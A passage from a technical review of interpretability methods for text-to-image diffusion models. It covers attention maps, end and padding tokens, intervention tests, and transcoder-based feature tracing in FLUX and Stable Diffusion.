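The vector for "dog" mostly represents a dog, but it probably also carries some of "cat". When "a cat and" was blocked, only 3% of the pictures showed just a cat and 9% showed a mixture, and cats should have been more common if the vector contained much of "cat". Some leakage is likely because mixtures were about twice as common as when "and a dog" was blocked.

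Replacing the second animal's vector with one from "a photo of a dog" gives a similar result. The ratio of pictures with only the first animal to pictures with only the second fell from 2.30 to 1.45, so leakage into that vector explains only part of the preference. The share of pictures with both animals also fell, from 12% to 7%.

A gentler method, which adjusts the vectors to make them differ more, increased the distance between the two words' attention maps by about 14%. The overlap between maps for similar nouns therefore comes partly from the encoder. But the share of pictures showing both animals rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%, so separating the maps by this amount did little to make the missing animal appear.

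### End tokens

In the last row of the table, the image couldn't attend to any of the five words, but 96% of the pictures still contained at least one of the animals or a mixture. The information came from the tokens after the words. CLIP closes each prompt with an end token. As *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) explains, CLIP's training matches pictures to captions mainly through this token's vector. Stable Diffusion pads the prompt with more end tokens, and according to *STEDiff* (2026), one of them is enough to produce a similar picture.

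Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern in SDXL-Turbo. When they kept only the end token, 62% of the pictures matched the prompt, compared with 73% for the full prompt. For 55% of items, no single word's token could produce the item on its own. This test probably understates what the words contribute, because it also replaces the end token.

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) compared how a prompt's words and its end tokens affect the images made by Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 3,000 pairs of prompts, they combined the words of one prompt with the end tokens of the other. The images matched the prompt that supplied the end tokens more closely than the one that supplied the words, especially in the shape of the object. Colours and textures from the words still appeared, probably because a colour can be applied to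 any shape.

They also swapped only the end tokens' keys, which set the attention weights, or only their values, which hold the content. A question-answering model scored from 0 to 1 how well each picture fitted the two prompts.

| Swapped part of the end tokens | Fit with the words' prompt | Fit with the end tokens' prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Values | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Keys and values | 0.33 | 0.44 |

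Swapping the values changed the picture without directly changing any attention weights. In the swapped runs, the maps for the words took the shape of whatever object the end tokens had supplied, so the map for "chair", for example, outlined a different object. In a CLIP-based model, a noun can therefore have a sharp map even if its own token contributed almost nothing to the shape.

When a noun's map is meant to explain an object in such a model, the end token's map is worth plotting too. If both maps cover the object, blocking the noun's token will show whether the object still appears without it. Yi and colleagues found that earlier end tokens mattered more than later ones, so the first is the most useful to plot.

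The start token comes before every word, so under CLIP's causal mask it carries no information about the prompt, yet it received over 90% of the attention. The other 76 tokens share less than 10%, or at most about 0.0013 each on average. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, that average is a fairer baseline for a word's weight than the uniform 1/77.

### Padding and template tokens

*Padding Tone* (2025) applies the replacement method to padding in six models, with 5,000 pictures for each condition. In Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 and FLUX.1 [schnell], replacing the prompt's padding vectors with blank ones after encoding made almost no difference. In two models whose encoders were trained together with the image generator, padding carried much of the prompt's meaning. In one of these, a U-Net with a LLaMA encoder, pictures generated from the padding alone matched the prompt better than pictures generated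 from the words alone.

In FLUX.1 [schnell], padding acquires content later, because joint attention lets it take in information from the image and the words. To detect this, researchers replaced tokens before every attention block at every step and used CLIP to measure how similar the resulting images were to those from the full prompt. Words alone scored 0.91, padding alone 0.72 and a blank prompt 0.46. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", padding alone produced a cosy style but did not match the prompt well.

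In joint-attention models, padding maps are thus most useful for questions about mood, style or detail that no word's map accounts for. The first fifth of the padding contained more than the second fifth, so it is worth checking first.

A bright map for a padding token is weak evidence that the token affects the image, because padding can be an attention sink. The sinks that Li and colleagues suppressed in FLUX.1 [dev] with little effect included the last text position, which is padding for any ordinary prompt, and the eighth. A word in the eighth position may therefore look important because of where it is. A simple way to check is to add a neutral word before it and plot the map again.

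In Qwen-Image, the counterpart is the five template tokens that follow the prompt. They received 76% of the image's attention to text on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, but only 29% on prompts of about 82 tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reports that replacing their encoded vectors with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the picture nearly unchanged. In single-step runs with very simple prompts such as "An apple", the object disappeared when the template tokens couldn't attend to the image in the first two blocks, but not when they couldn't attend to the prompt's words. The template tokens therefore seem to pick up the object's identity from the image, inside the denoiser. A map for "apple" in Qwen-Image should at least appear beside one for the template.

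### How much context the image model needs

In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed the context from every word at once by replacing each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences that had the word at the same position. The averaged vector keeps the word's general meaning and its place in the prompt, but no information about its neighbours. These are the GenEval scores.

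| Model | All prompts, full vectors | All prompts, no context | Two objects, full vectors | Two objects, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 66.0 | 63.9 | 82.6 | 77.5 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 70.4 | 70.7 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 82.3 | 71.3 | 92.7 | 58.9 |

FLUX.1 evidently does not need the encoder's context for prompts like these. For a prompt with a green backpack beside a yellow suitcase, the attention map for "green" was diffuse at first and then settled on the backpack. The vector for "green" contained nothing about backpacks, so the denoiser itself linked the color to the object.

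This is compatible with the pool table result, where context changed the picture, because a model can use context when it is available without needing it. In FLUX.1 the two results support each other, since replacing "zebra" with a cleaner vector improved the picture. Both also indicate that a word's pieces belong together. T5 splits about 32% of the words in COCO captions, and Spingarn and colleagues got worse results when they averaged each piece separately, because "housework" and "workhouse" then have the same pieces.

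With U-Nets, by contrast, pictures made without context were at least as good as the originals for only 0.2% of prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% in SDXL. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets rely on the encoder to interpret language. Their method also removes the prompt's summary from the end token, and both factors probably contribute to the poor results. When they trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer on coloured shapes with the same T5 encoder, which has no such summary token, the U-Net still did much worse without context (26% against 68%).

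The results for FLUX.1 may not hold for its successor, FLUX.2, which takes its text vectors from the language model Qwen3. FLUX.2's large loss on two-object prompts suggests that those vectors contain more about neighbouring words, but it could also mean that the model performs poorly with averaged vectors of any kind. The single-token test of Kaplan and colleagues would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs it on FLUX.2, a word map from that model needs the leakage check even when the prompt looks unambiguous.

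## Testing whether a map explains the picture

The leakage check shows what a token's vector means, but not whether the token's map marks where that vector affected the picture. Researchers test maps in three ways, each supporting a different claim.

| Test | What the map has to match | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation scores and human ratings | An object's outline or a person's judgement | Plausibility |
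| Prediction | A later outcome, such as a missing object | Usefulness |
| Intervention | The change in the picture after a change to the word or its attention | Faithfulness |

A map can match an object's outline and predict whether the object will appear, yet still fail an intervention test. Suppose attention to "dog" merely follows a dog that is already forming in the latent. The map will match the dog's outline, and a blank map will predict a missing dog, but blocking the attention might not change the image.

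Readers cannot always tell from a score's name what kind of test it is. For synthetic MRI scans, *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models* (Dey and Saikia, 2026) reports a "faithfulness score" that consists of weighted correlations and involves no intervention.

### The dispute over attention in language models

The best-known argument about attention as explanation concerns text classifiers, which Jain and Wallace (2019) studied in *Attention is not Explanation*. In these classifiers, a recurrent network first passes information along the text, so each word's vector also contains information about the other words. An attention layer then weights the vectors and combines them to reach one decision. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the decision, words with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance, and different weights should produce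 different decisions.

Jain and Wallace found that the rankings agreed only weakly, as measured by Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews, τ was about 0.39 between attention and gradients, and 0.34 between attention and the effect of deleting each word. With a simple encoder that didn't mix words, attention's agreement with gradients rose to 0.69.

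Different weights also often gave the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set that highlighted "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006. An exception was a classifier that looked for diabetes in hospital records. When it found signs of the disease, changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

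In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items instead of rearranging the weights. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and compared the effect with that of removing a random item. Removing the top item usually had the larger effect, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the decision. They then removed items one by one, ranked by attention or by gradients, until the decision changed. In every model with a context-mixing encoder, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

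Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the rankings disagree but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so forcing arbitrary weights on it breaks the connection between them. Alternatives are also easy to find in this task, because the classifier reduces a whole film review, 179 words on average in one dataset, to a single number that many different weightings can produce. In their view, attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

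They also checked whether the classifiers needed attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. The news classifier is therefore a poor test case for either side of the debate over whether attention explains a model's output.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler classifier that processed each word separately and used preset weights. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter that the other two sets lack, although on one of the four datasets the weights from the model trained to attend differently did just as well.

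Later authors took positions in between. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a view that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task, which gives some reason to examine image generators separately. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude that attention maps are good for forming hypotheses, but that testing them requires an intervention.

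### Which arguments carry over to pictures

The problem of mixed context applies here too, because CLIP and T5 also mix information between words. Researchers could test this in FLUX.1 [schnell], which does nearly as well on short prompts when given context-free word vectors. If mixing is the main problem, maps made with those vectors should predict a word's effect on the image better than ordinary maps do.

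The argument from alternative weights is weaker for Stable Diffusion than for a sentiment classifier, because weights that preserve a whole picture are much harder to find than weights that preserve a sentiment score. The classifier produces one number, whereas Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 × 512 picture has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers.

Inside a single attention head, though, different weights can give the same result. Suppose three tokens have the one-entry value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both produce 2, but a map for the middle token would be blank with the first set and fully bright with the second. This can happen whenever a head combines many more tokens than its value vectors have entries.

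Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to forced attention weights applies to image experiments too. Weights copied from another run at least come from the same model, but the model computed them for a different prompt. A strange picture may result from this mismatch between weights and prompt, and so reveal little about how attention works in a normal run.

Pictures also share a more basic problem with text, the one in the "red" and "fox" example: attention weights leave out the size of what each token passes on. For image position i and token j, the contribution to a head's output has the length

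w_ij · ‖v_j‖

where w is the attention weight and ‖v‖ the length of the value vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. A weight map would show the first token nine times as bright, although the second contributes more than twice as much. When *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) describes the weights as representing each token's "contribution", it leaves out this factor.

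*Order in the Court* (2021), a study of disagreement between explanation methods, credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a correction that accounts for the length of the value vectors. Anyone who can record attention weights can also record these vectors, so the corrected map takes little extra work. It still doesn't measure influence, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use what remains.

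### Copying maps to preserve a layout

The strongest evidence for attention maps comes from copying them. In Prompt-to-Prompt, Hertz and colleagues run an old and a new prompt side by side from the same starting noise. At each step, they give the new run the old run's attention weights M but keep the value vectors V* of the new prompt:

output = M V*

When a new prompt reuses the attention weights from the original picture, the new words supply the content and the copied weights determine how much of each word every position receives. With the same seed, pictures of other cakes kept the composition of the original lemon cake only when the weights were copied. Since nothing else differed, copying the weights must have preserved the composition.

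Hertz and colleagues also varied how long the copying lasted. Copying only in the early steps could preserve the composition while letting the new object take its own shape, but copying throughout a run could force a car into the shape of a bicycle. The weights therefore influence the layout most while it is forming.

Two further experiments come closer to testing a single word. In one, Hertz and colleagues copied only the weights for "butterfly" and changed the rest of the prompt. The butterfly kept its structure and appearance in new surroundings. In the other, they multiplied the weights for one word by a factor c between −2 and 2 and left the other weights unchanged. Scaling "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball" made the ball more or less fluffy. A graded response is better evidence than a single change, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to make the ball steadily fluffier as c rises.

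These selected examples show that attention weights affect the picture, but Hertz and colleagues didn't report success rates. They also didn't measure whether the changes fell where the word's map was bright.

### Predicting failures from early maps

Early attention maps can help predict how a picture will turn out. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict a picture's ImageReward, an automatic score based on human preferences, from attention maps recorded during generation. The network was trained on 15,000 COCO captions and tested on another 5,000. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores in runs of 25 steps.

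| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The examples from FLUX link scattered maps to failed objects. When the model left out the building blocks in a playroom scene, the map for "building blocks" was already scattered at step 5. In a picture that correctly showed a woman carrying bananas on her hat, each object had a compact map. Cui and colleagues illustrate this pattern with selected pictures. They measured the quality of the whole picture but don't report how often a scattered map precedes a missing object.

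Part of that result may reflect the prompts, because some prompts are harder to draw than others and the maps contain information about the prompt. Cui and colleagues do not compare their predictor with one that uses only the prompt. They also chose test pictures to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

Choosing between seeds is a better test because the prompt stays the same. When Cui and colleagues used the predictor to pick one of ten seeds, the average ImageReward rose from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a predictor with a correlation of 0.75, the ordinary correlation for FLUX at step 5, should gain roughly 0.75 × 1.54 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations. If the FLUX gain of 0.04 were that large, scores for different seeds of the same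 prompt would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, yet the predicted scores in the published examples range from 0.31 to 1.46. More likely, the predictor is much better at distinguishing prompts than seeds.

The method is still useful because it cut the time for choosing among ten seeds from 147 seconds to 43. But a good prediction wouldn't show that scattered attention caused a failure. The attention may scatter because the latent contains no trace of building blocks, which leaves no position that matches the words well. One could test for causation by concentrating the attention at step 5 and counting how often the blocks appear. Chen, Tseng and colleagues ran a similar test in which they moved two animals' maps further apart, and this hardly increased the share of pictures showing both.

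Attention doesn't predict failure in every setting. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when it did not.

### Maps contain more than places

Copying attention weights can also spoil an edit. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to change a dog to a rabbit and a black car to a coral one. When they copied the weights in all cross-attention layers, the dog didn't fully become a rabbit and the car didn't turn coral. Both edits succeeded without copying.

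Liu and colleagues tested what the attention maps contain by training small classifiers to name an animal or colour from the maps alone. Each dataset had 2,000 samples and ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives averages over the ten classes and the model's 16 attention layers.

| Map | Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention for the animal word | Animal | 94% |
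| Cross-attention for the colour word, pictures of cars | Colour | 86% |
| The same, trained on cars and tested on other objects | Colour | 49% |
| Cross-attention for "car" | Colour | 32% |
| Cross-attention for "a" | Colour | 12% |
| Self-attention | Animal | 40% |
| Self-attention | Colour | 13% |

The results for "a" and "car" fit the way CLIP passes information only from earlier words to later ones, since "a" comes before the colour word and "car" comes after it. The figure for "car" is uncertain, however, because there were only about 80 test maps, judging by the published fractions.

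High accuracy alone does not show that the denoiser uses this information. Each colour word has its own key, so its maps may have a typical strength or pattern that a classifier can learn. The failed edits are stronger evidence because the copied weights changed the outcome. This likely happened because some attention heads specialise in certain colours or materials. Copying the weights from a black car would then make those heads respond as they did to "black", even though the value vectors come from "coral".

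This finding counts against reading a map as a record of location alone, but it is also evidence that attention weights influence the picture. Copying the weights kept the car from changing colour, which couldn't have happened if they had no effect.

A more serious problem is that word maps leave out self-attention, which much of the layout depends on. When Liu and colleagues copied only cross-attention, the new pictures lost much of the original structure, such as the grass behind a dog and the shape of a car. When they copied self-attention in every layer and for 90% of the steps, the result matched the original so closely that the edit failed. Copying it in layers 4 to 14 for 40% to 80% of the steps preserved the structure and allowed the edit.

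This seems to conflict with the lemon cake results, where copying cross-attention was enough to preserve the composition. But Hertz and colleagues used Imagen, which has a different design, and neither team reports how typical its examples are.

Liu and colleagues then compared their self-attention method with Prompt-to-Prompt on pairs of original and edited pictures. They used CLIP directional similarity, which measures whether the picture changed in the same direction as the text.

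| Pictures | Pairs | Prompt-to-Prompt | Self-attention copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated cars | 756 | 0.245 | 0.266 |
| Photographs of cars | 3,321 | 0.229 | 0.261 |
| Generated ImageNet subjects | 1,182 | 0.240 | 0.256 |
| Photographs of ImageNet subjects | 1,092 | 0.243 | 0.247 |

The gains are largest for cars, where every edit changed the colour. This fits the explanation that copying cross-attention also copies the old colour. The measure doesn't compare layouts, so these scores can't show which method preserves structure better.

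### When the map and the model disagree

The carrot study offers a way to compare a map with what the denoiser does. Fathi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 as a classifier. They added noise to a picture, had the model predict the noise under several prompts, and chose the prompt that gave the smallest error. The pictures showed two kinds of fruit or vegetable, and the prompts had the form "a purple carrot and another object".

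On 1,500 pictures with natural colours, the model matched the named object with its own colour 21% of the time and with the other object's colour 64% of the time. On 669 pictures with unnatural colours, the figures were 62% and 34%. The model's preference reversed, but the attention patterns were nearly the same in both sets, so they can't explain the reversal.

The two sets differ in more than colour, which weakens the comparison. The natural pictures were real and the unnatural ones came from the image generator DALL·E 3. The model also recognised the colour of a single object in 78% of the natural cases and all of the unnatural ones.

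Fathi and colleagues also mapped where the model would alter the picture to fit a prompt. They ran one denoising step, decoded the result and compared it with the original. Comparing these error maps with the attention maps for "carrot" gives four cases.

| Colours in the picture | Colour named in the prompt | Attention map falls on | Largest alteration falls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | The carrot's | Carrot | Aubergine |
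| Natural | The aubergine's | Aubergine | Aubergine |
| Unnatural | The carrot's | Carrot | Carrot |
| Unnatural | The aubergine's | Aubergine | Carrot |

The attention map follows the colour in the prompt, while the alteration depends on whether the picture has natural colours. They agree in only two of the four cases. The second row shows that an implausible map can be more faithful than a plausible one. The map looks wrong to a person, who expects "carrot" to mark the carrot, but it matches the place where the model would alter the picture.

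These are a few examples, and the error maps do not isolate the word "carrot" because they also reflect the rest of the prompt and errors the model would make under any prompt. Comparing predictions with and without "carrot" would isolate the word's effect.

In another example from the same study, a word mostly affected an object it didn't describe. After a full denoising run with the prompt "a square table and another object", a round clock beside the table had taken on square forms, while the table had hardly changed. Without the word "square", the clock stayed round. A map for "square" that covered only the table would look right but miss most of the effect.

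### A test for one word's map

A user who wants to rely on a map can test it on the model and prompt they are using. For example, they can test whether the map for "dog" shows where the word affected the picture.

1. **State the prediction.** Choose the layers, heads, steps and threshold for the map, and mark its bright region. The prediction is that removing "dog" will change the picture mainly inside this region.
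2. **Change the token.** Keep the seed and all settings, and replace the token's vector with a neutral one, such as the average vector at that position across unrelated prompts. Deleting the word instead would also shift the words after it.
3. **Measure where the picture changes.** Subtract the old latent from the new one, square the differences and calculate what share of the total lies inside the region.
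4. **Compare with other seeds.** Repeat the test with a new map for each seed, and also score each change against a map from a different seed.
5. **Compare with a random token.** Replace another word from the prompt and measure the change inside the region marked for "dog".

The measured share needs to be compared with the size of the region, since a large region will contain much of any change. The ratio is called enrichment:

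enrichment = share inside the region / region's share of the area

Suppose the bright region covers 20% of the picture and contains 80% of the map's total brightness, but only 30% of the change. The enrichment is 0.80/0.20 = 4 for the map and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for the change, where an even spread would give 1. The word's effect is therefore somewhat concentrated in the bright region, but much less than the map's brightness is.

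Replacing a random word tests whether even this modest concentration is specific to "dog". A region with fur and other fine detail may change whenever anything in the run changes. If replacing the random word puts 28% of the change in the region, its enrichment is 1.4, and almost none of the concentration is specific to "dog". If it puts 20% there, the enrichment is 1, and the change from replacing "dog" is more concentrated in the region than the change from replacing the random word. The random word should visibly change the picture, because the location of a tiny change means little. Serrano and Smith used the same kind of control when they removed random items.

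Comparing the map with maps from other seeds tests whether it fits this particular picture. If a map from another seed predicts the change equally well, the map may only show where dogs usually appear. Repeating the test across seeds shows how much the results vary. If the difference in enrichment between "dog" and the random word has a standard deviation of 0.4 across 20 seeds, its standard error is 0.4/√20, or about 0.09. Chance could easily produce an average difference of 0.1 but is very unlikely to produce one of 0.5.

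Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar comparison by training their classifier eight times from different random starts. Few people can retrain an image generator, so the practical alternative is to change the starting noise. This measures variation between pictures rather than between models.

A poor result for the finished picture doesn't always mean the map is wrong. Running the same test on one denoising step, with the noisy latent held fixed, measures the word's direct effect. If the enrichment is 3.5 for that step but 1.5 for the finished picture, the map was close to right about where the word acted, and later steps spread the change. This spreading may be one reason attention predicted the changes so weakly in Kong and colleagues' deletion test.

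If nothing changes, another token may have supplied the same information. In a CLIP-based model, the end tokens are the most likely source, so they are worth replacing along with the word. Kadem and Zheng note that setting parts of a model to zero can produce activations that never occur in normal use. An averaged vector reduces this risk, which is another reason to choose one in step 2.

### Checking maps with random weights

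Another control is to replace some of the network's learned weights with random numbers and make the map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the map doesn't depend on the learned values of those weights. Serrano and Smith cite *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues that applied this check to image classifiers. Hertz, Liu, Cui and Fathi and their respective colleagues report no such check for their attention maps.

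The check needs adapting for diffusion models, because a denoiser with random weights can't generate a picture. A researcher could save the noisy latents from a normal run, randomise only the projections that produce the queries and keys, and then pass the saved latents through the denoiser again. This would remove the learned match between words and image positions but leave the rest of the network intact.

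Random projections could still produce a convincing map. Late in a run, the positions on a dog have similar internal features, and a random projection tends to keep similar features similar, so the whole dog may appear brighter or darker than its surroundings whatever the word is. Repeating the check with several sets of random projections gives a baseline for segmentation scores. If the normal map for "dog" has an IoU of 0.60 and the random ones average 0.35, only the 0.25 difference is evidence of a learned link between the word and the dog.

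## Tracing features across layers and steps

Even a word map that passes these checks only connects a token to a set of image positions and leaves out the computation between them. For example, FLUX.1 [schnell] usually draws a red sign when given the prompt "a white stop sign". The maps for "white" and "stop sign" could both highlight the sign without showing why the model drew it red. Feature tracing tries to recover the missing computation by breaking the network's activations into features with readable meanings, such as "red area of the image", and calculating how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one.

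### Transcoders

DifFRACT, the tracing method of Mazur and colleagues, works on the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1. In each block, attention moves information between positions, and then a small network called the MLP transforms each position separately. A sparse autoencoder can list the features in an MLP's input and output, but it can't easily show how the input features produced the output features, because a feature usually spreads over many neurons and each neuron has its own nonlinearity.

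A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the output through a long list of features, few of which are active at once:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

z = ReLU(W_enc x′ + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The first line adjusts the input according to the denoising step t, because activations differ between high and low noise. The other two lines work much like a sparse autoencoder, except that training compares ŷ with the MLP's output instead of its input. A penalty on the total activation, rather than a fixed limit, keeps most features at zero.

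Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for the image and one for the text in each of the first 16 blocks. Each has 49,152 features, with an average of 23 to 605 active at a position, depending on the block. The adjustment for the denoising step matters mainly for text. Without it, the text transcoder's error doubled in one block, and in another the transcoder needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error. At equal sparsity, transcoders did as well as sparse autoencoders or slightly better.

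The transcoders still only approximate the MLPs they replace. With all 32 in place, the final latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The images kept their composition but differed in texture and small objects. DifFRACT therefore stores each transcoder's error and adds it back during tracing.

### Dividing one feature's score among its sources

A trace starts from a target, which is a single feature at one position, in one block and at one denoising step. DifFRACT runs the model once on the prompt and then simplifies the network in three ways that leave its result for this input unchanged:

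1. It freezes the attention weights at the values they had in the run.
2. It freezes the divisor in each normalisation, which otherwise depends on the input.
3. It replaces each MLP with its transcoder plus the stored error.

As long as the same features stay active, the target's score h before the ReLU is now a plain sum. An earlier feature with activation z contributes

A = z · (gate ⊙ direction)ᵀ g

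The gate is the factor by which the block scales its MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. The gradient g measures how much h rises when that stream changes at the source's position. Because g passes back through the frozen attention, a text feature can be credited with contributing to an image feature. The stored error contributes (gate ⊙ error)ᵀ g, and the token or noisy patch that entered the first block contributes the dot product of its vector with g. Before pruning, these contributions add up to h − b, where b is the sum of the constant terms.

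Here is an invented graph for the stop sign. The target is a red feature with h = 3.0 and b = 0.5, so the contributions from its three sources must add up to 2.5. For simplicity, all three sources share the gate (1, 0.5) and the gradient (2, 1).

| Source | Activation | Direction or error | After the gate | Product with g | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text feature "stop sign" | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.6 | 3.2 |
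| Text feature "white" | 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.3) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Transcoder error | none | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | | 2.5 |

"White" lowers h, the input to the red feature's ReLU, but "stop sign" raises it by more. Without the "stop sign" feature, h would be −0.2 and the ReLU would turn the red feature off. This prediction assumes that removing the "stop sign" feature leaves the attention weights unchanged, which may not be true in the real model.

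### Building and pruning the graph

DifFRACT repeats the calculation to trace each source back to its own sources. It expands the most influential features first and stops after 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on an H100 processor. A second kind of error node holds the contributions of the unexpanded features.

The method measures influence by converting contributions into shares, multiplying the shares along each path to the target, and adding the products. In the example, "stop sign" contributes 3.2 of the 5.1 units that reach the target, measured in absolute value, or 63%. If an earlier "traffic" feature supplied half of the input to "stop sign", its influence along that path would be 0.63 × 0.5, or about 0.31.

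The raw graph of an image feature has a median of 10,356 nodes. Adding up each feature's contributions over all positions reduces this to about 900, but a feature that adds 2 in one place and subtracts 2 in another then appears to have no effect. Pruning keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence, separately for image and text, and the connections that account for 98% of what remains. After pruning, a typical graph for an image feature has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections. Mazur and colleagues inspected 50 to 100 nodes of each graph and grouped features that respond to the same tokens, so the explanations depend partly on human judgement.

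### From text to image

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features, each with its own prompt, at all four steps of FLUX.1 [schnell], then repeated this for FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium at matching noise levels. The table gives the percentage of all attribution, ignoring signs, that came from the text side.

| Noise level | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium |
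|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first step) | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| About 0.75 | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| About 0.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| About 0.25 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

The text share had to start high because the latent is pure noise at the first step, so the image side can contribute little. The final share of 5.4% measures only what the prompt adds directly at the fourth step, and the prompt's total effect on the picture may be far larger. Each graph covers a single step, so a cat that the prompt put into the latent at the first step counts as an image source at the fourth.

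Stable Diffusion 3.5 shows the trend only partly, with more than a third of the attribution still on the text side at the lowest noise level. At its first step, 51% of attribution came from the text embeddings without passing through any text feature, compared with 26% and 23% in the two FLUX models. Its graphs therefore leave more of the text's influence unexplained.

An intervention on FLUX.1 [schnell] supports this timing. Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations of the text features for "cat" by −30 in either the first two steps or the last two. Annotators who didn't know which steps had been changed compared 36 images per condition with the originals. The early intervention removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, and the late one removed it from none.

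Multiplying by 0 would switch the features off, whereas multiplying by −30 reverses them and makes them thirty times as strong. The 72.2% therefore measures their effect at an extreme setting, which may be larger than their normal contribution. The late result is stronger evidence, because even this setting left every cat in place. It also agrees with the prompt-switching experiments, in which new words stopped affecting the image long before the end of a run.

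### Why the stop sign stays red

In the colour experiment, Mazur and colleagues used an image-stream feature that responds to red areas of any object. In its graph for "a white stop sign", text features that associate stop signs with red had positive connections to it, and features for "white" had negative ones. The researchers tested suppression on the stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate. Suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in a minority of the 30 seeds per prompt. Suppressing three associated text features as well produced it in 26 to 30 of the seeds.

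Changing four features might work better than changing one simply because it changes more. To control for this, every four-feature intervention in a second experiment combined the red feature with three text features, and only the method of choosing those three differed. All interventions multiplied the activations by −80. The experiment used eight prompts with 30 seeds each, and one annotator labelled the pictures without knowing the condition. The table gives percentages.

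| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| None, red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

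The graph's lead over the next best rule, 82.1% against 76.7%, is not statistically significant. A user who only wants the right colour could choose features by co-activation, which needs no graph. Features chosen with the graph destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, that difference shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

The graph's features destroyed the object in about 33 of the 240 pictures (13.8%). Thirty of these were for one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", which lost the strawberry in every picture. The other seven prompts lost only about three objects in total. A strawberry may depend on its colour to be recognisable in a way that a stop sign does not, but eight prompts are too few to tell how often this happens.

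The graph's advantage was larger on the other two models, where only a vision-language model scored the pictures. On FLUX.1 [dev], the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% of the pictures that were red without intervention, compared with 62.7% for the features chosen by co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rates were 65.7% and 41.4%. However, the graph's features destroyed a third of the objects on that model and the co-activation features destroyed 57.6%, so neither set is a usable repair for it.

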